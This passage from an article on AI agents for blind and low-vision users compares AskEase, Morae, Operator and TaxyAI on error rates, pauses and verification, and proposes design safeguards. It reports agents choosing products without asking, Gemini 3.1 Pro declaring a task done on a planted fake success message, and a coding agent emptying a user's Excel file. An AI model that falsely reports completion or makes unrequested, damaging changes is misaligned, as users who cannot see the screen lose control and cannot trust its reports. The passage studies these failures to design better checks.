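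A separate test comes closer to measuring an error rate. Two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, turned off their displays and followed AskEase's instructions for 45 tasks. They completed 18 (40%) with the first set of instructions and another 25 after up to three revisions, for a total of 43 (95.6%). The first instructions weren't enough for 27 tasks, but some of those instructions may have been correct but hard to follow.

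The paper reports that AskEase directed a tester to Chrome menus that don't exist and gave a participant an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell. The menu error is easier to detect because the user can't find the menu, whereas the incorrect formula still produces a number, which may look plausible.

Users can also ask AskEase to confirm the result. In one of the paper's scenarios, a student follows AskEase's instructions for adding page numbers, then has it describe the screen to check that the numbers are at the bottom left. This check relies on the same model that wrote the instructions.

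### Morae: stopping for the user's choice

Peng and colleagues designed Morae, a browser agent, to address a problem from their field study, in which agents made choices without asking the user. Before each step, the model (GPT-4o) writes and answers questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several products match the request or whether a date is missing. If something is unclear and the model has enough information to explain the options, Morae pauses and creates a small form that works with a screen reader, where the user can compare options, such as flavours, and select one. If it needs more information, it collects that first.

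The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae made 69.8% of the necessary pauses, compared with 59.1% for Operator. Of the pauses Morae made, 59.7% were correct, and the rest were unnecessary or came too early. On tasks that didn't need a pause, Morae succeeded 44.8% of the time and Operator 55.5%.

Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on tasks in Target's online shop, Google Calendar and Google Docs.

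| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Completion time in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |
| Rated awareness of results, out of 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Morae has the most thorough error measurements of the three systems, covering failed tasks, missed choices and badly timed pauses. But Peng and colleagues don't report how often Morae itself falsely announced success. The awareness ratings can't show this rate, because a user who believes a false report may feel fully aware of the result.

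### Pausing before choices and final steps

An agent needs to pause both when the user has a choice and when the next step is hard to reverse. Recognising a choice takes judgement, and Morae's results show that models often get it wrong. Steps that are hard to reverse are easier to handle with a fixed rule. The field-study agent had instructions to ask before purchases, deletions and messages, but not before adding an item to a cart. With that rule alone, the agent could still choose the lemon water without asking, and the shopper would not hear a question until checkout.

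If that question is "Shall I order the cheapest sparkling water?", it only repeats the shopper's request and doesn't describe what is in the cart. Ordinary code could instead take the details from the checkout page: "Lemon sparkling water, 12 cans, $5.49, repeat monthly, on. Place order?" The shopper would then know about the flavour and the subscription before paying.

Participants in the studies wanted control over what the agent does. One told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." But frequent pauses slow people down and may teach them to agree without listening. One of Morae's users suggested letting each person set how often the agent stops. Peng and colleagues propose that the agent pause more readily for payments than for scrolling.

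### Reading the result from the interface

Software can read the result from the interface after the action instead of relying on the agent's account. It could compare the cart before and after, much as Coral does in the test by Kanchi and colleagues, and then speak the product name, quantity and price exactly as the shop gives them. If the cart hasn't changed, the software shouldn't let the agent report a change.

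A success message may not be enough to show that a task was completed. In the test with altered websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an Amazon return and received a fake success response that the researchers had planted. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. An entry in the shop's order history would be better evidence of a purchase, and the file itself would be better evidence of a PDF export.

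The check should also cover things the user didn't ask to change. *MobileGym* (2026), a test environment for phone agents, counts "unexpected side effects" separately from false completion. An agent that buys the right water but also ticks a box for a monthly delivery would pass a check that covered only the water.

Some results, such as the colour of a slide, aren't in the accessibility tree. Morae lets users request a visual check from a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the two models may make the same errors, and Peng and colleagues don't report how accurate the check is.

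### Offering undo

When a step is easy to reverse, an agent can act first and then offer to undo it. Peng and colleagues suggest a message such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" with links for inspecting the result. This interrupts the task less than asking permission for every step. Blind and low-vision participants in the *A11y-CUA Dataset* study wanted easy undo and a spoken account of what the agent was doing.

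Undo helps only if the user knows that something is wrong. The shopper won't remove the lemon water without knowing about the lime, so the message also has to mention the alternatives. An undo button also can't recall a sent message, and a shop may have dispatched an order by the time the customer tries to cancel it, so the model needs to pause before sending a message or placing an order.

Agents can also cause damage that the application's undo command won't reverse. One participant in the AskEase study used a coding agent for the comparison tasks, and it emptied his Excel file. He could continue only after duplicating the file by hand. An agent could save a copy before making changes, so that recovery doesn't depend on the user having one. Restoring the copy can also fail, so the software should reopen the file and check that the data is back before it reports success.
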